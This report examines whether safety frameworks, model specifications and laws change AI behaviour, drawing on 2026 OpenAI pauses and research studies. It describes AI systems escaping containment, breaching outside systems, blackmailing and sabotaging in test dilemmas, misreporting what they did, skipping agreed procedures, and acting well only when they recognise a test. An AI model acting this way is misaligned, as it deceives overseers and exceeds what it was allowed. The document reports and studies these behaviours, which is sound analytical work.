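| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | From 7 August | The Critical threshold |
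| Held back its largest training run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Restricted Astra's advanced cyber abilities | From 3 September | The Critical threshold |

Even the Astra measures may have been partly a response to the breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the Astra slowdown as required by the framework. But it also quoted Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI was therefore already making some of these changes when Astra's results came in.

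OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". By then it had extended its new monitoring to training and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as Sol, which it rated High. The framework did not require OpenAI to stop training models at that level, so the company did more than it had to. This is good for safety but suggests that the framework was not the main reason OpenAI acted.

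OpenAI may have done less with Astra than the rule required. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards, but the company paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated the model Critical, and that the new controls were the safeguards it had to specify. But it defined many of these requirements only in the weeks after the breach, and it decided for itself that it had met them. California can now fine a developer for violating its own framework, so any shortfall may also matter legally.

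OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. It had postponed GPT-5.6 in June while US officials reviewed the cybersecurity risks (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). It could expect at least as much scrutiny of a stronger model, and it told the White House that it planned to delay Astra.

Some commentators doubted that safety was the real reason for the pause. Liu (2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese report on the pause, quoted an online commenter who asked whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a failed run. But OpenAI restarted its large run within weeks and released a much stronger model, which makes a failed run less likely. Pausing was also expensive, because Liu reported that investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's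 growth. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion.

Anthropic and Meta provide a rough comparison, because both disclosed breaches by their own models within about two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk, so the other two had presumably made no such commitment. In February, Anthropic had removed its language about pausing, which is consistent with the idea that a framework's wording affects what a developer does. But the three companies and their incidents differed in many other ways. Anthropic had also restricted access to Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, so a developer might limit such a model regardless of its framework.

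Most likely, the breach caused the general pause, while the threshold led to stricter treatment of Astra and probably lengthened the delay to the largest run. This is a real effect on how the company developed and released a model, but a much smaller one than the headline "OpenAI pauses training because of its safety framework" would suggest.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1

OpenAI's stricter controls soon failed. On 20 September a model escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which cites OpenAI's incident report. It got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

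OpenAI announced this pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Condon quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It gave no date for resuming and said it expected to have to pause again.

The escape weakens the case for the August measures. OpenAI had spent heavily on separating risky training from the internet, and a model got past that separation within about a month. Staff seem to have done what they promised, but it did not work. But the company did stop again when its controls failed, which might have been harder without the practice it had in the summer.

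Three days later OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable successor. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had planned an October launch. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

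This decision is better evidence than the August pause in one respect, because OpenAI measured a specific fault in a model and kept that model from the public. It is weaker evidence about the capability thresholds. GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical in cybersecurity, so no new threshold explains why OpenAI released it and withheld GPT-6.1. The framework does list honesty and obedience to instructions among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model, and GPT-6.1 had become worse at both. But Jain spoke of "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", which could refer to the framework or to another internal standard. The August changes may also have helped, because they included alignment tests that an Astra model must pass before staff can use it.

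The timing is another reason for caution. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. At a staff meeting around that time, Altman had discussed a joint pause with rival companies. The shortage gave OpenAI less to lose from a delay, but it can't explain the August pause, because Astra was not yet on sale then.

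OpenAI may also have given up less than it seemed to. A LessWrong post, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that OpenAI could train GPT-6.1 largely within a week, and that pauses in training will mean little if successors are this quick to produce. This is a strong objection to using the length of a pause to measure how much a developer gives up. It applies less well to a cancelled launch, because OpenAI lost the chance to sell a better model in October, however quickly it had trained it.

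### OpenAI's earlier record

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, which would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The two researchers who led the team left in May 2024, and the company disbanded it. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more. The pledge had no yearly schedule and no independent check, so the public learned of the shortfall only when insiders talked to a journalist.

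In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for safety, down from months. OpenAI published the second version of its framework the same month. In it, OpenAI says that more frequent releases require automated tests that staff can run quickly, with occasional deeper investigations. Automated tests may be just as good for some dangers, but the change also suited OpenAI, which wanted to release models faster.

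OpenAI's record on biology is better. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it strengthened its safeguards, expanded testing and brought in outside experts. By its account, it acted before a model had definitely crossed the threshold, as it later did with Astra. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that in July 2025 the company also postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, to allow more safety testing. It had an obvious reason to wait, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

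The difference between these promises may lie in whether OpenAI had to keep them before releasing products. It could launch products without giving the 2023 team its computers, and product staff could not use any machines the team received. The biology threshold made safeguards a condition of release, which created the kind of pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

That pressure seems to work mainly when a launch is near. OpenAI had been preparing for stronger hacking abilities since at least December 2025, when its *Strengthening cyber resilience* described plans for an advisory council. It released its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February 2026. But it wrote much of its security standard for Critical models that summer, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

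## Tests of whether written rules change how models behave

If the frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI had any effect, it was through people deciding what to build and release. A written rule can also be applied to a model directly, and its effect is then much easier to study. Researchers can train copies of one model on different material, or give a model the same task hundreds of times with and without a rule, whereas they can't observe what OpenAI would have done in 2026 had it never written a Preparedness Framework.

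### Two routes from a document to a model

One way written rules can change a model's behaviour is through training. A developer can train a model on its specification, on documents that discuss it, or on sample answers that another model has rewritten to fit it. The developer can also use the specification to decide which answers to reward. The effect then lasts even when nobody mentions the rule.

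The other way to give a model written rules is to put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can do this. For example, the invented hiring company could tell a language model that summarises applications not to mark people down for career breaks. Adding such a rule takes almost no effort, but everything else in the conversation also affects the model's output, and deleting the rule removes its effect.

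A corporate principle doesn't change how a model behaves unless somebody turns it into training material, a test or an instruction. Google's heading "responsible development and deployment" may prompt staff to do one of those things. The page it appears on might also end up in the web text that models learn from, but one page among trillions of words is unlikely to matter.

### Training on Claude's constitution

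The best evidence on training comes from Anthropic's own staff. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent could achieve its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, the model is about to be wiped and could blackmail the employee responsible with emails that reveal the employee's affair. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

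The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. They then changed the content of the sample answers, and finally the situation itself. They measured the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with answers that avoid the wrongdoing | About 30 million | 15% |
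| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those dilemmas and answers | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the conversations in the last row, the user has the ethical problem and the model only gives advice, so the training looks quite unlike the test. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations that closely resembled the test.

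In this training, a Claude model wrote a first answer to each request for advice, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. This is strong evidence that the rewriting mattered, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the constitution's content from the benefit of a careful second draft, which might have improved the answers whatever document the model consulted.

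Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well, none of which were written to resemble the test. With a large enough set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments on a small Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents survived a later round of reinforcement learning, which could have erased it.

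These results show that text describing good conduct can improve a model's conduct, which no study of engineers or company disclosures could show. It is less clear how much the wording of Anthropic's constitution matters. The researchers suspect that any stories portraying AI as kind and ethical might have been enough. A sharper test would be to train the same model on two specifications that differ on some point, and check whether the two copies then differ on it too.

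### Why better test scores did not always carry over

Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered misbehaviour on the test, but not on separate automated audits that looked for a wider range of problems. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Their explanation begins with a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. In the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from human writing about AI, including science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on thousands of examples of refusing blackmail can teach a model to behave well in that situation and others with the same structure, but it doesn't prepare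 the model for different situations.

Anthropic's released models followed this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas like the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone during the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The copy of Sonnet 4 trained on the advice conversations also did best overall on an older version of the broad audit.

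Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose methods carried over well to the situations they tested, because Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out. A developer can therefore change its model's behaviour by training on its specification, but it can't assume that the change will reach situations it hasn't tested.

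### How well models match their developers' documents

The training experiments concern one company's methods. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared several companies. The researchers split three developers' published rules into 118 statements, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each. They then collected answers from 16 models by six developers, and other models judged whether each answer complied.

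The study's main measure is whether a company's model follows the company's own rules, as judged by the company's own model. This is a deliberately low bar. Anthropic's model met it for 82% of prompts, OpenAI's for 76% and Google's for 64%.

These figures don't measure how often the models break rules in ordinary use, because the researchers picked prompts that had drawn a range of good and bad answers from GPT-4.1. That choice may also have made the test harder for OpenAI's models than for others. Google's rules were the 2022 rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, so Google's low score may mostly mean that nobody trained the newer Gemini models to follow them.

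A high compliance score doesn't show that the document caused the behaviour. Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's specification more often overall than OpenAI's own models did. Most developers want a model that is honest and avoids helping criminals, so a model can satisfy rules like these even if its developer has never read them.

Unusual rules provide better evidence of whether a specification changes behaviour. Under OpenAI's specification, most refusals should be a single sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. GPT models generally did this, while most others, including Anthropic's, wrote longer refusals that the judges often found preachy. This difference is consistent with the specification having shaped OpenAI's training, but OpenAI may instead have written down a style its models already had.

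Other parts of training can also override the specification. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o more inclined to flatter users and agree with them, which the specification told it not to do. OpenAI had changed the rewards used in training but not the written rule, and it blamed the weight it had given to different kinds of feedback.

Compliance is hard to judge. One OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule and a judge that applied it too literally. If a developer used the same judge to reward its model in training, the model could learn to give worse help in an emergency even as its compliance score rose.

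### Specifications that contradict themselves

A model can also break a specification because no answer would satisfy all of it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* by having AI models write more than 400,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user who is about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

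The researchers collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of scores to measure disagreement. They reasoned that five OpenAI models trained under the same specification should give similar answers where the specification is clear and different ones where it is unclear.

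Three AI judges then compared the OpenAI models' answers with OpenAI's specification. An answer failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or could not tell.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole collection | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which all 12 models disagreed strongly | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
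| Requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues are most interested in the last column. If five models give very different answers and all fail, the document may be at fault. But difficulty could explain part of the pattern, since a hard question would produce more disagreement and more failures even under a perfectly clear specification.

The examples are more convincing than the percentages. The specification required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help. If a request could come from a researcher or a criminal, and the document doesn't list that danger, a model breaks one of these rules whether it answers or refuses. In another example, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Refusing fits the rule on factual accuracy but conflicts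 with a rule about presenting views from across the range of opinion.

The judges also often disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 marked 48% of a set of 5,000 answers as failing, while OpenAI's o3 marked 36% as failing, and their verdicts matched only about two-thirds of the time. For example, when a user wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, o3 passed an answer that left both out because everything in it was true. Claude failed the same answer because the omission was misleading.

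Several of the researchers had ties to Anthropic and were testing a competitor's document, but they chose it because no other developer had published one as detailed. Any long specification is likely to contain conflicting rules. A company can then defend almost any answer by citing one rule or the other, so adding rules can make a specification look more rigorous while making violations harder to prove.

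### Rules placed in a model's instructions

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested the second route. They set up twelve models as a purchasing assistant called Penny, which helped staff at a fictional company choose suppliers and was told to watch costs. An employee needed printer toner. Three suppliers without an environmental certificate charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered within three days. Two certified suppliers charged at least $5,200 and took a week or more.

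With no rule in the instructions, the models chose a certified supplier in 0% to 8% of trials. When the instructions said that a state regulation "requires" certified suppliers, without mentioning a fine, the models chose one in 83% to 100% of trials. Nothing else had changed, so the added sentence caused the difference.

The effect depended heavily on the wording and on the model. These are the results for six of the twelve:

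| Model | No rule | "Requires", no fine | "Requires", small and unlikely fine | "Recommends", no fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 100% | 88% | 78% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 100% | 34% | 46% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 100% | 48% | 60% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0% | 83% | 62% | 36% |

Most of these figures come from about 25 trials, so small differences may be due to chance, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. Gemini always followed the requirement when it was stated alone, but usually bought the cheaper toner when the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. When the fine was large and likely, it again complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced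 a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

Grok complied in every trial when the regulation "expects" certified suppliers, but in 8% of trials when it "recommends" them. This could be a problem for a company whose policies often use phrases like "should consider" and "where appropriate". But it's not obviously a fault in the model, since a recommendation is optional in ordinary English.

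The same point affects the study's headline result, that compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. That range combines three versions of the rule. One required certified suppliers, one only mentioned that a regulation existed, and one stated that following it was "not mandatory". The researchers counted choosing a cheap supplier as a violation in all three. In the trials that used "requires", average compliance ranged from about 77% to 100%. A good part of the remaining difference comes from how the models responded to small fines.

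Pressure from inside the company had a larger effect. The researchers tested this with the version that mentions a regulation without requiring anything. When they added a board policy that put cost first, Qwen 3.5 Flash went from choosing a certified supplier every time to never choosing one, with no fine in either case. Ethics staff described a similar pattern in interviews, with a general principle giving way to a specific commercial target.

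When the fine was small and an employee said the toner had to arrive fast, no model chose a certified supplier in more than 9% of trials. The researchers then added an instruction to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request". Only Qwen's compliance recovered fully, and no other model chose a certified supplier in more than 45% of trials.

This test was rather unfair, because the employee also said that both certified suppliers were too slow. A sensible assistant might have replied that no supplier was both lawful and fast enough, and suggested asking the legal department. The researchers excluded trials in which the model named no supplier, so that reply would not have counted as compliance. Still, many models named a supplier that was unlawful, or at least one the regulation seemed to discourage, when they could have raised the problem.

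Two other findings are more encouraging for a company that wants to enforce its rules. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model's answer mentioned the rule, so a reviewer could have spotted the problem. When an employee asked the assistant to double-check, most models kept a lawful choice and often corrected an unlawful one.

Okamoto and colleagues tested a single kind of purchase with mostly open-weight models, and included neither Claude nor OpenAI's leading models. Their percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to how a company's own assistant would behave. A company could copy the method in an afternoon by running its own tasks with and without each rule and counting what changes.

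### Agreeing to a procedure and skipping it

A rule about how to do the work is harder to enforce than a rule about an outcome anyone can check, such as the choice of supplier. In *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), a user tells an AI assistant to open fifty files one at a time, without scripts. The assistant agrees, then processes them all with a single command. Shin compared what six models wrote with the automatic log of what they did. In the default set-up, no model followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it all ten times but never followed it.

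This is like an engineer ticking the box for a bias test without running it. Nine people who read only the models' written replies could not identify any of the fifteen sessions in which a model had really complied. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose to about 75%, so removing the shortcut seems to have worked far better than forbidding it.

The broader claims need more caution. Shin is the sole author, the models tested are now old, and the default result rests on ten sessions per model. The paper's introduction also gives two figures that can't both be true of the same sessions: 0% compliance across 1,380 sessions and five kinds of task, and 97% compliance when the task was to keep an audit trail.

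Shin also offers a proof that the gap is inevitable when training rewards a model's words and ignores its actions. The proof may be right under that assumption, but developers increasingly train agents on tasks where the reward depends on the result. The practical advice holds despite these objections. A company that wants to know whether an agent followed a procedure should check the log of its actions rather than the agent's own account.

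### When passing a test is a performance

A model can also do well on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition, it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The true rate could be higher, since the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

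A model that recognises tests can be compared to Volkswagen's cheating software, although nobody needs to have intended the deception. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling its blackmail test. Narrow training and test recognition are both plausible reasons for the model's perfect score of 0%. An outsider who saw only that score could not have told whether one of them explained it or the model behaves well everywhere.

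Public tests are especially easy to train for. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a Claude model searched the literature, then proposed and tested training methods for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and privacy violations. For all ten, it found a way to improve scores on the chosen public benchmarks without making the trained model less capable. This could be very useful for safety, but a developer can now easily raise its score on a known benchmark, whether or not the improvement extends beyond that benchmark.

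A test is more convincing if the developer did not train on anything like it and the model can't easily tell it from real work. For this reason, Okamoto and colleagues put their assistant in an ordinary workplace chat. Checking a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed a test is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so Lindsey's team is working on monitors that inspect the model's internal activity.

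A model's behaviour outside the tests is the hardest check to fake. Anthropic says it has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In the summer of 2026, Claude models still gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity testing, while running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so its tests had found them but its training had not removed them.

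## How outside audits and binding laws compare

A company that discloses a fault in its models does not have to fix it. Outsiders can add pressure by testing a product and publicly naming its maker, and legislators can set penalties for breaking a rule. Voluntary frameworks should be compared with audits and laws as they work in practice, because companies can comply with binding rules for show too. The best measurements come from older studies of chemical plants, face-analysis software and hiring tools.

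### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1989 the main trade association of American chemical companies created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and by 1990 only 14% of the public viewed the industry favourably. Every member had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

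King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used legally required reports of toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

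Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis, which compared each company with itself over time. However, that analysis had few changes in membership to examine, because most members had joined at the start. Neither analysis showed any benefit from membership.

The industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully claim progress. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other companies began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a smoke screen, making careless companies harder to tell from careful ones. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

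Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. They predicted membership from facts that should not affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. However, long-standing association members may have differed from other companies in ways that did affect pollution, which would bias the estimate.

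Membership seems to have done more to prevent accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, voluntary AI frameworks may also work better against failures that hurt the developer, such as theft of a model, than against those that hurt other people.

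The programme may have helped the industry's reputation whether or not it reduced pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others once the industry had a self-regulatory body. Before 2002, the programme did not require outside certification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

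### Face-analysis software that outsiders tested

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. In December 2017 they sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. They publicly named the three companies two months later.

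In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups.

| Company | Named in the 2018 audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
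| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

Kairos and Amazon are a poor control group because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. But other details suggest the audit caused much of the change at the named companies. All three released new versions within seven months, and the largest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

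This goes further than any of the workplace studies' findings, because the researchers measured the finished product before and after. No law or company principle required the test. They could run it because anyone could pay to use the software, the result was a simple number, and each company could see its rivals' scores.

But the improvement was narrow. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, examined 189 algorithms, mostly on the different task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Companies can also choose flattering measurements. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured about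 17%.

These results are now out of date and don't measure the accuracy of today's products. The method is also hard to apply to the dangers that frontier safety frameworks address. Outsiders can't buy access to an unreleased model, and publishing the questions that got a chatbot to help with a biological weapon would be dangerous.

### Employers that decided whether the law applied to them

New York City's Local Law 144 is a binding version of the invented hiring company's bias rule. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent audit every year and publish the results. The auditor must compare selection rates by sex, race and the two combined. This audit would catch the unfair treatment of Black women that the invented company missed by testing for sex and race separately.

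But the city set no pass mark. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the software shortlists 30% of Black women and 50% of white women, the most-selected group, the ratio for Black women is 0.6. Federal regulators generally start to suspect discrimination when the ratio falls below 0.8. An employer could publish the 0.6 and keep using the software without breaking the city's law, though it might face a claim under federal law.

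For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search employers' websites for up to 30 minutes each in late 2023, as a job applicant might. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had published both.

The law covers only tools that strongly influence a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A missing audit could mean that an employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues therefore don't conclude that employers with missing audits broke the law. They call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up message, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

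Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked reassuring. But several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well recommend withholding a bad audit, since the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day and the audit could help an applicant win a much larger discrimination case. The city also relied on complaints to find violations, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints.

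A larger follow-up, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found little improvement. After hundreds of hours of searching, the researchers had found 116 audits by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which made it hard to check for progress.

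Missing demographic data can also hide a tool's failure to meet the 0.8 threshold. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.84. If another 50 women did not state their sex and the tool selected only ten of them, the true rate for women is 52 out of 150, and the ratio falls to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that applicants with missing data could often change whether a tool appeared to meet the threshold.

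The law did change some employers' behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had given them up too, even without enforcement. Whether applicants benefited is unclear, because the people who replace the software may also be biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

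### How a company's own promise becomes enforceable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves even more to the companies it regulates, because they write the frameworks it enforces. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. The law concerns catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

The first public accusation that a company had violated California's new AI safety law came within weeks. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a misaligned model at that level, and that the company did not seem to have them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

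OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that kind of independence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

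As in the dispute over New York's hiring tools, the company decided whether its product met the condition that triggered the rule. A regulator with technical staff might be able to settle the question by testing the model, but an outsider can't settle it from the published text alone. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not say whether it was investigating.

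In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control over a model, and had not done so for the Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to check than the earlier complaint, which depended on a disputed reading and an imprecise test, because anyone can see whether a document exists. SB 53 may therefore be much better at making companies publish what they promised than at making them build adequate safeguards.

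California's SB 53 was also of little use against the Hugging Face breach. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called the veto a mistake. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions in the legislature after lobbying by the technology industry.

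Even so, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, in late September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November, and the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and endangering it by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the safety claims at issue as deceptive.

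Deception and public nuisance are older legal claims than SB 53, so a published safety promise can create legal risk even where no AI law requires a company to keep it. Florida had made a similar accusation in June, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for allegedly hiding ChatGPT's risks (Fortune, 2026). A court may reject these accusations, and none of them is evidence that a framework or a law has changed a model.

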